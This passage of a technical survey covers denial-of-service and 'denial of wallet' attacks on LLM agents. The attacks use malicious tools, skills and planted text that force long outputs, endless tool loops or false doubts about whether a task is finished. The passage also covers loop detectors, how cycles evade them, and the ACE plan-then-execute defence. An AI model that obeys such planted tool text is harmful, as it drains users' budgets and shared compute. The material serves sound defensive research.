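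Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to pressure on the cache and competition for processing time. The cache never filled in these tests, so competition for the cards' computing power and memory bandwidth probably caused much of the slowdown. With more attacked tasks, the cache could fill, and new requests would have to wait for space. Energy use also rose, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench.

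This experiment is the clearest evidence that a correct answer can be an attack on availability if producing it takes a lot of computation. The people running the other jobs never chose the tool and can't tell from their own logs why their work has slowed down. The effect would probably be much smaller at a large commercial provider, which spreads customers over many machines and limits each customer's use. A company that runs its own model on one server has less protection.

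### The attack in a working agent

Zhou and colleagues used a simulator in which each task had one tool, and the tools returned placeholder values. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) applied the idea to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people extend by installing skills (packages of instructions and code). Its malicious skill also required several steps with a long list of numbers before it returned its result, and it described these steps as a security check by the data provider.

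The tests used a full installation of OpenClaw, with its normal instructions, files and tools, and paid accounts for three commercial models. The table compares a normal request with the most demanding version of the skill, which required 2,000 numbers at each of five steps.

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Output tokens, attacked | Cost, normal | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
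| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 (16.4×) | 1,273 | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 (2.9×) | 3,667 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 (5.1×) | 5,333 | $0.19 | $1.01 |

Writing out all five lists would have taken at least 10,000 tokens, but no model wrote much more than half that. OpenClaw lets the model run code, so the models wrote short programs to produce the numbers. Gemini started writing out the list itself before it switched to a program, and DeepSeek used a program almost from the start.

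This avoided most of the writing, but at every turn the model still had to process OpenClaw's instructions, the descriptions of all enabled skills and the growing history. Dong and Lu then changed the skill so that one number in the list differed at each step, which kept the model from reusing an old list. DeepSeek updated its program, but the extra steps still used more tokens than the original attack.

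Claude's run is the only one in the table that failed. It used more than five times the normal amount of input, OpenClaw had to condense the history partway through, and the agent never returned the expected result. Dong and Lu call this a costly failure. An attack designed to preserve the answer can end the task by accident if it creates more work than the agent can manage.

The ratios don't isolate the effect of the attack, because Dong and Lu compared it with an ordinary request of a similar kind rather than with the same task using a benign skill. They also calculated the costs from token counts at list prices without a discount for cached text, so the dollar figures are upper bounds. For Gemini, about 91% of the attacked run's input came from the cache.

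A user might notice the attack because the task takes longer and the agent makes more calls. In one successful Gemini run, the agent made nine more model calls and six more tool calls than normal and took 56 seconds longer. A chat window may show those calls, while a terminal might show only short progress messages. A scheduled task may show nothing until someone checks the usage records.

### Hard puzzles and unfinished background work

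A tool can also raise costs by making the agent reason for longer, without requiring a long argument. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, text in an instruction or a tool's result leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page then presents a difficult problem, along with instructions that keep affecting the agent's reasoning in later steps. The agent works through the problem and then returns to its original task.

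In a shopping task, the attack increased Llama 3.1 70B's average time from 30 seconds to 325 and made it produce 9.7 times as many visible reasoning tokens. Its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 95% without the attack. The newer GPT-OSS-120B slowed from 28 seconds to 310, with no change in accuracy.

Those delays apply after the agent has opened the page. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first stage worked in 58% of shopping tests when the text came from the agent's environment, and the page then had its effect in 82%. Li and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate an overall success rate of about 48%. For Llama, an attacker who could see inside the model would reach about 87%. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

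*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool can waste resources even when everything it returns is true. The target is a company that sells software by subscription and pays for its agent's model calls. The attacker is a customer who gets a status tool added to the agent and also writes the request, a stronger position than a tool supplier normally has.

The request contains a normal task, such as creating a channel for a team, and an ordinary-looking instruction to confirm that some background work has finished before stopping. The status tool accurately reports whether that work is done. If other activity keeps adding work, the tool always reports that it is unfinished, so the agent keeps checking after it has created the channel.

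Yu and colleagues ran controls to show that the attack needs both the added sentence and a continuing supply of new background work. With Qwen3.8-27B and the original request, the agent made four calls and never used the status tool. With the added sentence but no new background work, it made five calls and stopped. With the added sentence and a continuing supply of new work, it made 40 calls, 36 of them to the status tool, and ran out of turns.

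Reviewing the tool and the prompt separately is therefore a weak defence, because each is reasonable on its own. The five scanners tested flagged none of 22 such tools, although a research detector that looks for status checks with no fixed end point flagged six. All the attacked runs passed the original task's checks, but those checks didn't cover the added request for confirmation, and the background work was simulated.

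### Why the ratios differ so much

The published ratios run from less than 3 to more than 14,000, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | What it compares with | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | The same task with an honest tool | 658× |
| Dong and Lu | Input tokens | A normal request to a full agent | 16.4× |
| Li and colleagues, main method | Visible reasoning tokens | The same task without the attack | 10.8× |
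| Yu and colleagues | Requests to other software | The original task | 93.9× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in a session | The session's own first call | 14,293× |

Zhang and colleagues' ratio is so large partly because it compares a whole session with its first call. In the illustrative run with 30 turns, the model reads 585,000 tokens, 117 times the 5,000 in its first call. An honest task of the same length would have the same ratio, so a high ratio is evidence of a long session but not, by itself, of an attack. The most expensive attack session the researchers priced cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for an honest one. In a separate test, they found that keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by only 21% to 36%.

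The size of the normal run matters just as much. A simulator with one tool and short answers has a tiny baseline, while OpenClaw has to read tens of thousands of tokens for many ordinary requests. Multiplying Claude's normal input by 658 would take almost 40 million tokens. Dong and Lu's costs for Claude work out to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 57,255 output tokens behind the 658× ratio would cost about $0.86, excluding input. Claude's attacked run cost $1.01 with an input ratio of only 5.1. The two attacks would cost similar amounts even though one ratio is more than a hundred times the other.

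Models that can write code can also avoid some of the work. OpenClaw's agents had a tool that could produce the list for them, while Zhou and colleagues' agents had to write it out themselves. The lower ratios in *Clawdrain* don't show that newer models resist the attack, because the experiments also differ in their baselines and in what they count.

An agent can also raise the ratio by writing code that makes many requests in one interaction. Yu and colleagues' highest figure comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 made about 2,722 software requests instead of 29. The agent could interact with that environment at most 60 times, so its code must have averaged at least 45 requests per interaction. These requests load the company's systems, but most didn't need a separate model call.

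In other *OverServe* tests, the ratio mostly reflects the experiment's turn limit. Qwen went from five calls to 40 when the limit was 40 turns, and from five to 200 when it was 200. Doubling the limit to 400 might have doubled the ratio. In a comparison limited to 40 turns, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7 times, but only 1.62 times on an estimate that counts repeated text once. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 142.4 times as many tokens from cycles across several tools, which also depends on how long a loop runs.

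Multiples alone are therefore hard to compare. Researchers should also report the added dollars and seconds, the limits on the run, and separate counts for new input, cached input and output, since each has its own price.

### Is a correct answer a denial of service?

One can reasonably object to calling this "denial of service", because the user asked for a forecast and got one. If any excess cost counted, every wordy tool would be an attack. DeepSeek's run in *Clawdrain* cost about 1.5 cents more than normal, and few users would call that a loss of availability. "Denial of wallet" describes the direct harm better.

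Researchers disagree about whether an attack can leave the task's result correct. The definition in *ACE* excludes tasks that finish correctly, whereas Li and colleagues, in *OTora*, require the answer to stay correct. They also treat an early failure as a successful defence because it stops further computation. That makes sense if the goal is to save computing time, but it doesn't help a user whose task has failed.

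A better test is whether the extra work exceeds a limit that matters to someone. Llama's average run of 325 seconds in *OTora* is slow but acceptable with a ten-minute deadline, and fails with a five-minute one. The attack and the answer are the same in both cases, so it would be odd to classify the attack by the answer alone.

A malicious skill can also use up a user's budget. Suppose a user has $50 a month for an agent that runs on Gemini. At the costs reported in *Clawdrain*, that pays for about 2,590 requests normally but only about 174 under attack, so an agent that normally uses the whole budget over 30 days would run out after two. Every answer before then might be correct, but the agent couldn't start any task for the rest of the month, including tasks that don't need the malicious skill. If the user has no budget limit, the agent would keep working and the bill for the month would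 be about $740.

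## Loops that keep the agent from stopping

A tool that spreads one forecast over many calls eventually delivers it, and the agent stops. Other attacks keep the agent calling tools until it reaches a limit or somebody intervenes. The agent may already have everything the user asked for, or it may be retrying a step that can never work.

### How an agent decides that it is done

In the picnic task, the fourth model call produces a plain answer instead of a tool call, and the host ends the loop without checking that the email was sent. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit completion. Other programs ask the model whether the task is complete, or rely on an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval. Outside checks are harder to fool, but they only work when a program or a person can verify the result. According to *LoopTrap*, the vast majority of production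 systems let the model decide whether the task is complete.

Products often combine several stopping rules. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that stops when the model calls a completion tool, replies without calling any tool, fails three times in a row to recover from an error, or reaches a step limit. If the model declares the task finished while items remain on its to-do list, the program makes it continue. This check prevents half-finished jobs, but if a tool's text led the model to add items to the list, the check would help keep the agent running.

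Any supplier's text in the context can sway the model's decision to stop. A malicious tool doesn't have to convince the model that work remains, because doubt is enough. Suppose that a model with a finished task stops at each step with probability *p*. On average it makes

(1 − *p*)/*p*

unnecessary calls. That is about 0.1 calls if *p* is 0.9, but 4 if *p* is 0.2 and 19 if *p* is 0.05. A tool that attaches the same text to every result can keep *p* low for as long as the model keeps calling it.

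### Tools that send the agent in a circle

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee and colleagues installed 14 malicious tools, spread over three servers, beside ordinary ones. Each does something trivial, such as storing a paragraph of analysis, and its description or result directs the model to make another call. Five of them imitate a careful way of working:

```
request --> analyse --> validate --> refine --> verify --> finalise --> answer
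               ^                                              |
               +---------------- more rounds -----------------+
```

The last tool requires high scores for confidence and completeness, then sends the model back to the first tool for more rounds. Other tools in the set add unrelated work, such as historical background for a programming question, before the loop restarts. Each call is a reasonable response to the previous result, so the model keeps calling the tools until it stops on its own or reaches a limit. A single tool can also create a loop by requiring another call with a higher number each time.

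The researchers tested five models in Qwen-Code, a coding assistant, with 44 ordinary tools and the 14 malicious ones. The table gives averages over seven programming problems that every model could solve in a standard installation.

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Ratio | Time, normal | Time, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 176 s | 449 s |
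| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 82 s | 2,260 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 77 s | 727 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 222 s | 1,580 s |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 89 s | 925 s |

Under attack, GLM-4.6 used 94% of its tokens on three of the seven problems. MiniMax-M2 used about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds on each of five problems. These totals are so similar that a fixed limit probably ended those runs. Lee and colleagues report that several runs never ended naturally and produced no output.

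In a simpler agent with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tools, the effect on accuracy depended on the task. On a set of science questions, five of six models stayed within eight percentage points of their normal scores but used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On short programming tasks, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy fell from 30.5% to 3.1% and GLM-4.7's from 40.9% to 9.2%. Lee and colleagues explain that programming and mathematics involve repeated checking, and each check gives the malicious tools another chance to redirect the agent. The agent then runs out of budget or spoils a correct solution while trying to improve it.

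Token counts can understate the damage. Kimi-K2-Thinking's score on competition mathematics dropped from 70% to 36.7% while using only 4% more tokens. These accuracy figures are fairly noisy, though, since GLM-4.7 scored higher on the same test with the attack than without it. The agent was also weak without the attack, as only two of the six models solved more than half of the programming tasks.

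Lee and colleagues tried only one defence, NoWait, which stops a model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" that tend to begin another round of reasoning. It didn't prevent the attack, and DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15.4 times its normal number of tokens on the mathematics test. NoWait can shorten the reasoning at each step, but the malicious tools add steps. The researchers didn't test stricter step limits or filters on the tool list. They also avoided commercial models because the attack might have broken the providers' terms of use.

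### Text that makes a finished task look unfinished

An attacker can get a similar effect without building a cycle of tools. In what Xu and colleagues call termination poisoning, the attacker plants text in a web page, a tool's result or a published skill, and the text distorts the model's estimate of how much work remains. If the agent normally finishes in *T* steps and takes *T*′ steps under attack, the attack succeeds when

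*T*′ > *αT*.

The main tests set *α* to 2, so a successful attack at least doubles the length of the run.

The researchers wrote ten kinds of text. Some give false progress figures or keep changing the goal, and others appeal to authority, to effort already spent or to the habits of experts. Others turn the task into endless checks of earlier checks, or praise or score the agent's work so that it seems worth improving. The researchers ran eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a collection of practical questions that need several steps and tools.

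Runs became 2.33 times as long on average. Of the ten kinds of text, praise had the largest effect, making runs 2.71 times as long. GPT-4o mini was the most vulnerable model, with runs 3.50 times as long, and GLM-5 was the least, at 1.31 times. GLM-5 and Grok-4 are both much newer than GPT-4o mini, but Grok-4's runs still became 3.36 times as long. Three of the kinds of text slightly shortened Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs.

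Tasks with a clear end point were generally harder to prolong. Text that claimed authority made technology tasks 3.58 times as long but mathematics tasks only 1.68 times as long, probably because a model can check that a sum is right. A history question has no clear end point because there is always another source to consult.

LoopTrap is a program that automates the attack. It first gives the agent a few trivial questions, with and without planted text, to find out which kinds of text prolong its runs. An LLM then writes several versions of the planted text for the task at hand and picks the most promising one. If the attempt fails, the LLM reads the record of the run, works out why and tries again. LoopTrap saves successful texts as patterns for later tasks. Under LoopTrap's attacks, runs averaged 3.57 times their normal length, and the worst was 25 times as long.

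LoopTrap's success rate of 86.3% is the share of model-and-task pairs for which at least one of 20 rounds succeeded, with up to three attempts per round. After five rounds the share was 79%, which would correspond to about a 27% chance per round if all rounds were independent and equally likely to succeed. LoopTrap also learns from the agent's reasoning in failed runs, whereas the attacker in the paper's threat model can't watch the victim and has to prepare the text in advance. A real attacker would have to refine the text on a copy of the agent, which is easy for a popular product and harder for a private one.

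An average of 3.57 times the normal number of steps also means most agents eventually stopped. A task that normally takes 6 steps would take about 21, and would fail only if the host's step limit were lower. The tests used simulated tools and measured the length of runs, not whether the answers were right. Xu and colleagues suggest having an independent program check progress against fixed criteria and having agents give less weight to claims about progress in retrieved text, but they tested neither idea.

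### Programs that the agent rewrites without end

Some agents write a program that calls all the tools a task needs, instead of calling them one at a time. The program runs in a sandbox, and the model sees only the final result. This saves tokens, but if the program fails, the model reads the error and writes a new one. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* shows how a malicious database server can turn this repair process into a loop:

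1. The user asks for something that is in the database.
2. The model reads the description of the tool that opens a connection. It requires a refresh of the session immediately afterwards, supposedly to validate the connection.
3. The model writes a program that connects, refreshes and then sends the query.
4. The refresh invalidates the connection, so the query fails.
5. The model writes another program. It follows the same description, so the new program fails in the same way.

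The agent never runs the query. The description misleads the model about how to finish the task, which really is unfinished, whereas the planted text in LoopTrap misleads it about its progress.

The attack worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and on agents that call tools one at a time. The paper rates it as worse for agents that write code, because they retry automatically, whereas a person can step in between failures when an agent calls tools one at a time. This helps only if someone is watching. The paper gives no success rates for this attack, and both models are now old. A better model might skip the refresh after seeing the error, although this would mean disobeying the tool's documentation.

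The paper describes the result as an infinite loop but also says that such agents normally have a retry limit. When the agent reaches the limit, it gives up and the task still fails. The failure also affects other suppliers' tools, because one program contains the whole workflow. An email step that comes after the database query never runs, while one that comes before it could send the same email on every attempt.

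The proposed defences include limits on running time and a separate LLM that checks tool descriptions for suspicious instructions before the agent writes any code. They blocked every demonstrated attack, but the researchers didn't test them against an attacker who knew about them. A reviewer could easily miss the refresh tool's description, since many honest tools have to run in a particular order. The fault is in the tool's code, which neither LLM can see.

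### Loops that nobody planted

Developers also create endless loops by accident. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 Python projects on GitHub for places where an agent could repeat costly work without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, reads the source code without running it.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common form that records its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. It needs this step because many loops aren't written as loops in the code. A developer may declare that step A leads to step B and step B back to step A, and leave the repetition to one of the eight agent frameworks IAL-Scan recognises. The program then draws these connections as a graph, finds the cycles and keeps those that call a model or tool, or that add to the stored history. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

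The search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. An LLM reduced these to 74, and the researchers manually confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six were false alarms because each cycle, though real, had a limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

One confirmed case is in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message requesting a proper one and calls the model again, so the history grows with each attempt, and there is no limit on attempts. In another project, LiteRAG, the agent keeps requesting a plan until the model returns one the program can read and accept, and the code discards the errors that would explain why a plan failed.

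All 68 cases lacked an effective limit, though some had a limit in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes drafts, taking at most ten turns on each, and a second agent sends every draft back until it approves one. The loop can still run forever because the number of drafts has no limit.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those examined, but this isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. Checking the alerts from two other methods revealed seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed, and there may be more that no method found. "Confirmed" means that the researchers judged the code capable of looping, not that they saw it loop.

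Hou and colleagues assume that the tools are not malicious, but in 28 of the 68 cases a tool's output can trigger the retry. A malicious tool supplier could exploit such code without influencing the model's decisions, because the program itself repeats the work whenever the tool returns an error.

Models also repeat themselves without any fault in the program. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a step as a loop when the agent makes a call it has already made and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B did this in 29.0% of its tasks with the full history in its context, and in 57.3% when the host summarised the history to save space. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with summaries, failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. (Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures.)

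One clear cause of loops is losing the record of a call. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest call and its result from the history, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. A tool that returns very long results could therefore make the agent repeat calls to other suppliers' tools, because the host would have to summarise the history sooner and might omit those calls.

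### Why matching identical calls is not enough

Many agents look for repeated calls. The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, and compares it with earlier ones. In the version given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, the agent is in a loop if two calls *i* < *j* satisfy

hash(*aᵢ*) = hash(*aⱼ*) and *j* − *i* ≤ *W*,

where *aᵢ* is the *i*-th call and *W* is the number of calls the program looks back. The terminal coding agent mentioned earlier uses a window of 20 calls and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions.

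Hashing calls detects a loop only when the agent repeats exactly the same call, because changing one character of an argument changes the hash. A refining tool receives a new draft every round, and a tool that requires a higher number each time never receives the same argument twice. A rewritten program is also a new argument, even if only a variable's name has changed.

Long cycles can also escape checks for repeated calls. If an agent cycles through all 14 of Lee and colleagues' malicious tools and makes one ordinary call after each, the cycle is 28 calls long, so a window of 20 never contains the same call twice. In their tests, adding ordinary tools often made the attack use more tokens. On the programming tasks, GLM-4.7 used 7.6 times its normal number of tokens when only the malicious tools were present, and 14.6 times when ordinary tools were there too. The researchers suspect that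 ordinary calls make the repetition less obvious.

Looser checks catch more cycles but can interrupt honest work:

| What the program compares | A loop it could miss | Honest work it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | Refining a new draft on every round | Asking whether a slow job has finished |
| Tool, arguments and result | A status report that includes the current time | Rereading a file after a summary has dropped it |
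| Tool only | A cycle spread over many tools | Reading fifty different files |
| Meaning of the text | New but irrelevant work on every round | Making small corrections to a long document |

Researchers have tried to detect loops by comparing the meaning of an agent's calls. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) looks for a repeating pattern of calls and then measures how similar their contents are, which can reveal cycles that either method would miss alone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard for agents that submit answers to test questions. After three submissions in a row, an LLM judges whether they all mean the same thing, and the guard ends the run if they do. On most of the tests, however, a single call to another tool between submissions restarts the count.

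Correctly detecting a loop may not change what the model does next. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses a call identical to an earlier one and returns the earlier result. It reduced the share of tasks with a loop only from 57.3% to 46.7%, and the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. Qwen3-8B kept proposing repeat calls about as often as before.

Training the model worked much better. The researchers paired each repeated call with the next different, useful call in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the later one. This cut the share of tasks with loops to 6.1% and the average task length from 15 steps to under 5. The success rate rose only to 25.9%, though the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 37.7% to 44.8%. The training targets repeats the agent produces by itself, so it may not help against a tool that demands a slightly different call each time.

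### What a check for progress would need

A host could instead check whether the agent is getting closer to finishing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends intervening if the agent's state hasn't changed for *k* steps. This rule would never trigger if the state included the conversation, which grows with every call.

The host needs to keep a list of the results that the user's request requires, stored where tool output can't change it. For the picnic task, the list is the date, the forecast and a sent email. The host marks a result complete only on evidence from an authoritative source, such as the email server's confirmation that the message was sent. When all three are complete, the host requests the final answer, even if a tool has returned an instruction to validate again.

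If the list has *m* results and the host intervenes after *k* calls in a row without a new result, the agent can make at most *mk* calls before it finishes or the host intervenes. With three results and *k* = 5, the limit is 15 calls, though a malicious tool could still waste four calls before each result.

Such a list is hard to write for open-ended work. A research task may need 50 searches before the host can tick off an item, so *k* has to be large, which allows more waste. Planted text can also prolong these tasks most easily. The host could break the work into smaller questions and require a source for each answer, but a person or a model still has to judge whether each answer is good enough. If an LLM does this after reading the tools' output, that output could influence its judgement too.

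The host also needs a way to respond when the agent stops making progress. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing DNA data, reminds the model to summarise its results and finish. The reminder stopped 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran until they reached the limit on calls. The loops were accidental, and a reminder might be less effective against a tool that keeps returning requests for more work. In that case, the host could remove the tool and let the agent continue with its remaining tasks.

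## Fixing the plan before any tool is read: the ACE architecture

Most of the attacks described so far work because a model reads a tool's text and then decides what to do next. ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), the defence that Li and colleagues designed after attacking IsolateGPT, removes that decision by having an LLM write the whole plan as a short program before it reads anything from a tool. Ordinary code then runs the program. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, calls this approach "plan-then-execute" and cites ACE as a formal version of it.

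### Writing the plan

ACE's abstract planner is an LLM that receives only the user's request, so the descriptions of installed tools can't influence it. It first invents the tools the task would need, which Li and colleagues call abstract apps. Each has a name, a description, and a data type for every input and for the output, but no code. For a request to summarise a document, the planner might invent one tool that loads documents and another that summarises text.

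The planner then uses a restricted version of Python to write a program that calls these imaginary tools. The program can branch, loop, ask the user for input and display results. A "for" loop can only count through whole numbers, a "while" loop has to depend on a single variable, and the program can't break out of either loop early. These restrictions make it easier to check the plan automatically before it runs.

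### Matching each step to a tool

The concrete planner replaces each imaginary tool with an installed one. It first discards the installed tools whose descriptions are too different from the imaginary tool's. An LLM then compares the imaginary tool with each remaining candidate separately. If the two do the same job, the LLM writes small functions that convert the inputs and outputs between the two formats.

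Comparing one pair at a time blocks Planner Manipulation, in which QuickRide's description told the planner to leave out MetroHail, because the LLM doesn't see QuickRide's description when it judges MetroHail. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) reports a similar attack on a planner that reads all the descriptions together. A description that led the planner to exclude a web-browsing agent cut the share of tasks passed from 84.31% to 37.25%. A filter that cleaned the descriptions restored the original rate, so hiding the tools from the planner isn't the only possible remedy. But a filter has to recognise the attack, while ACE's planner doesn't need to because it never sees the descriptions.

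When several tools match the same step, ACE prefers the plan that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network, and chooses at random between plans that need equal privileges. It also uses labels supplied by the user to reject any combination of tools that would send private data to a tool without clearance for it.

### Running the plan

The orchestrator is a trusted program that starts the other processes and carries data between them. The plan runs in its own container, without access to the user's files, and can't call tools directly. When it reaches a tool call, it sends a request to the orchestrator and waits. The orchestrator runs the tool in a separate container, checks that the output has the right type, and passes it back to the plan. If the tool runs past a preset time limit, the orchestrator stops it and reports the failure to the plan.

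IsolateGPT also ran its tools in separate processes, but an LLM then read their results to choose the next step. In ACE, a result only becomes the value of a variable in the program. A tool can still use an LLM internally, for example to summarise a document. Hostile text in the document could spoil the summary, but it would not change the next line of the program.

### The two taxi fares again

With ACE, the request for a taxi fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue could go like this:

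1. The abstract planner invents a fare calculator that takes two addresses. It writes a plan that calls every installed tool of this kind and displays the results. (The planning language has a function for finding them all.)
2. The concrete planner compares QuickRide and MetroHail with the imaginary calculator, one at a time, and accepts both.
3. The plan calls QuickRide, which returns its warning about criminal activity instead of a fare.
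4. The orchestrator passes the warning back as a piece of text, and the plan stores it.
5. The plan calls MetroHail and displays both results.

The user sees MetroHail's fare next to a strange warning from QuickRide. The warning can't end the task because no LLM reads it. The plan also displays the results directly, so no LLM writes a final answer that might leave out the fare.

The outcome is less certain if the plan requires a number. The orchestrator would reject the warning because it has the wrong type. Li and colleagues don't explain how a plan recovers from a failed call, and they list no control statement for catching errors. If an error stops the program, QuickRide could still keep the user from getting MetroHail's fare. The orchestrator could avoid this by recording the result as missing and letting the plan continue.

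The planner might also write a plan with only one fare calculator, since the user asked for "the fare". If both tools need the same privileges, ACE would choose QuickRide half the time, and in those cases it would never call MetroHail. An ordinary agent could read QuickRide's useless answer and then try MetroHail, but ACE's plan can't change.

### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, which Wu and colleagues had also used on IsolateGPT. In each case, one tool's output contains instructions to use another tool to steal data or do harm. ACE never called the attacker's tool, whichever models the researchers used.

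This is strong evidence that a tool's output can't add steps to the plan but, as with IsolateGPT, only weak evidence about availability. Li and colleagues also ran their own three attacks from the IsolateGPT study and report that ACE blocked them all. They support this by arguing from the design and illustrating each attack, but don't report the number of trials. The argument is convincing for attacks that need an LLM to read the tool's output.

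ACE had a perfect security score but failed to complete many tasks. The table shows the share of cases in which it found the right tool, the share of those in which the tool ran without an error, and the share that succeeded overall.

| Abstract planner / concrete planner | Right tool found | Tool then ran correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3-mini | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B / same | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% |
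| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / same | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o / same | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |

Even with the best pair of models, about a quarter of the tasks failed, and over 70% of those failures came from not finding the right tool. In one example, a user asked ACE to "find my future flight". The abstract planner invented a tool that finds future flights, while the installed tool searched for existing reservations. The concrete planner treated the two as doing different jobs, so the task failed. A planner that had seen the installed tool's description would probably have interpreted the request correctly.

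In another example, ACE found the right Dropbox tool for looking up a file's details, but the conversion code looked for the file's size in the wrong part of the result and crashed. Neither tool was malicious or faulty. Both failures still count as losses of availability under this report's definition, because the system had the means to complete the tasks.

Li and colleagues give no completion rate for an undefended agent on the same cases, so it isn't clear how many of the failures ACE caused. ACE's completion rate could be lower for longer tasks. If each step of the picnic task independently had a 75.2% chance of success, all three steps would succeed about 43% of the time. Newer models might do better, since the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but they would still have to plan without information about which tools the user has.

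### How a tool could still stop a fixed plan

ACE's design should also block several attacks that Li and colleagues didn't test. A request for another call with a higher step number has no effect if no LLM reads it. An enormous result can't push the user's request out of the context, and a refusal string in a result can't block later model calls. But a malicious tool can still disrupt a task in some other ways. Except where a source is named, these points are inferences from the design, not test results.

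The simplest way for a tool to disrupt the plan is to return nothing. The plan waits for each tool call to finish before it continues, so every call to an unresponsive tool lasts until the time limit. If the plan calls a weather tool once for each of 30 cities and the limit is 60 seconds per call, the tool can delay the later steps by half an hour.

A tool can also return useless data of the right type, such as a fare of $0 where the plan expects a number, or "forecast unavailable" where it expects text. The system would keep executing the plan and might email the team a message with no forecast in it. Li and colleagues' utility test required a valid output from the right tool but didn't require that output to be true.

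ACE's preference for low privileges could make this easier. Each tool's developer declares which privileges the tool needs, so an attacker could declare that a malicious weather tool needs none. ACE would then prefer it to a legitimate weather tool that needs network access. The malicious tool couldn't look up a real forecast, but it wouldn't have to if the attacker's goal was to keep the legitimate tool from running.

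False data can also make an agent follow the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, demonstrated this on a similar design, in which an LLM plans everything in advance and a separate model looks at the screen while the plan runs. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website, even though the attacker hadn't changed the plan. The researchers then tried two kinds of cross-check, but some versions of their attacks got past each one.

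Loops are another weakness. If a plan repeats a step until a tool returns "true", a tool that always returns "false" would keep the loop running. Li and colleagues' analysis of private data assumes that every loop ends, but doesn't check this. Even a loop that counts up to a number supplied by a tool could run for days if that number were very large. A time limit on each tool wouldn't help if every call returned quickly, so the whole plan needs a limit too.

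An endless loop in ACE would at least cost less than one in an ordinary agent, because the program repeats without calling the planning model. The only model costs would come from tools that use an LLM themselves.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The picnic task is easy to plan because each step is clear from the request, but many tasks aren't like this. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing build may not know how many errors there are, because fixing one can reveal the next. A researcher may ask it to run an experiment described in a file that the planner hasn't read. If the experiment needs data from the web, the plan will need a step that the planner couldn't have predicted from the request.

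A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing extra branches. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for plans that used ordinary tools such as email and calendars. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that didn't run.

These fallbacks helped a lot. The planner had up to three attempts at each of 60 tasks. It solved 11 with a basic prompt and 35 with a prompt that required it to check the screen before acting and to plan for failures.

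According to the abstract, the method keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, at least one of five plans worked on 62 of 109 tasks. On the first attempt, the plan worked on only 31 tasks, or 28%. A user who can't tell which of five plans has worked, or whose task sends an email or spends money, can expect a success rate closer to 28%.

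Calling the planner again before every step, while still hiding the tools' results from it, didn't solve the problem. When Foerster and colleagues tried this with the UI-TARS agent on the same 60 tasks, the agent solved 33.3% on the first attempt, compared with 41.7% using a complete plan written in advance. Replanning also used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the complete plan used 1.88 times as many.

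### Keeping suspect tools apart

Tool-Guard, which Shi, Wang and colleagues presented in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), lets the agent choose each step as it goes. It defends against malicious tool descriptions that lead the agent to misuse other tools. In one example, a backup tool's description causes the agent to email private account information to an attacker.

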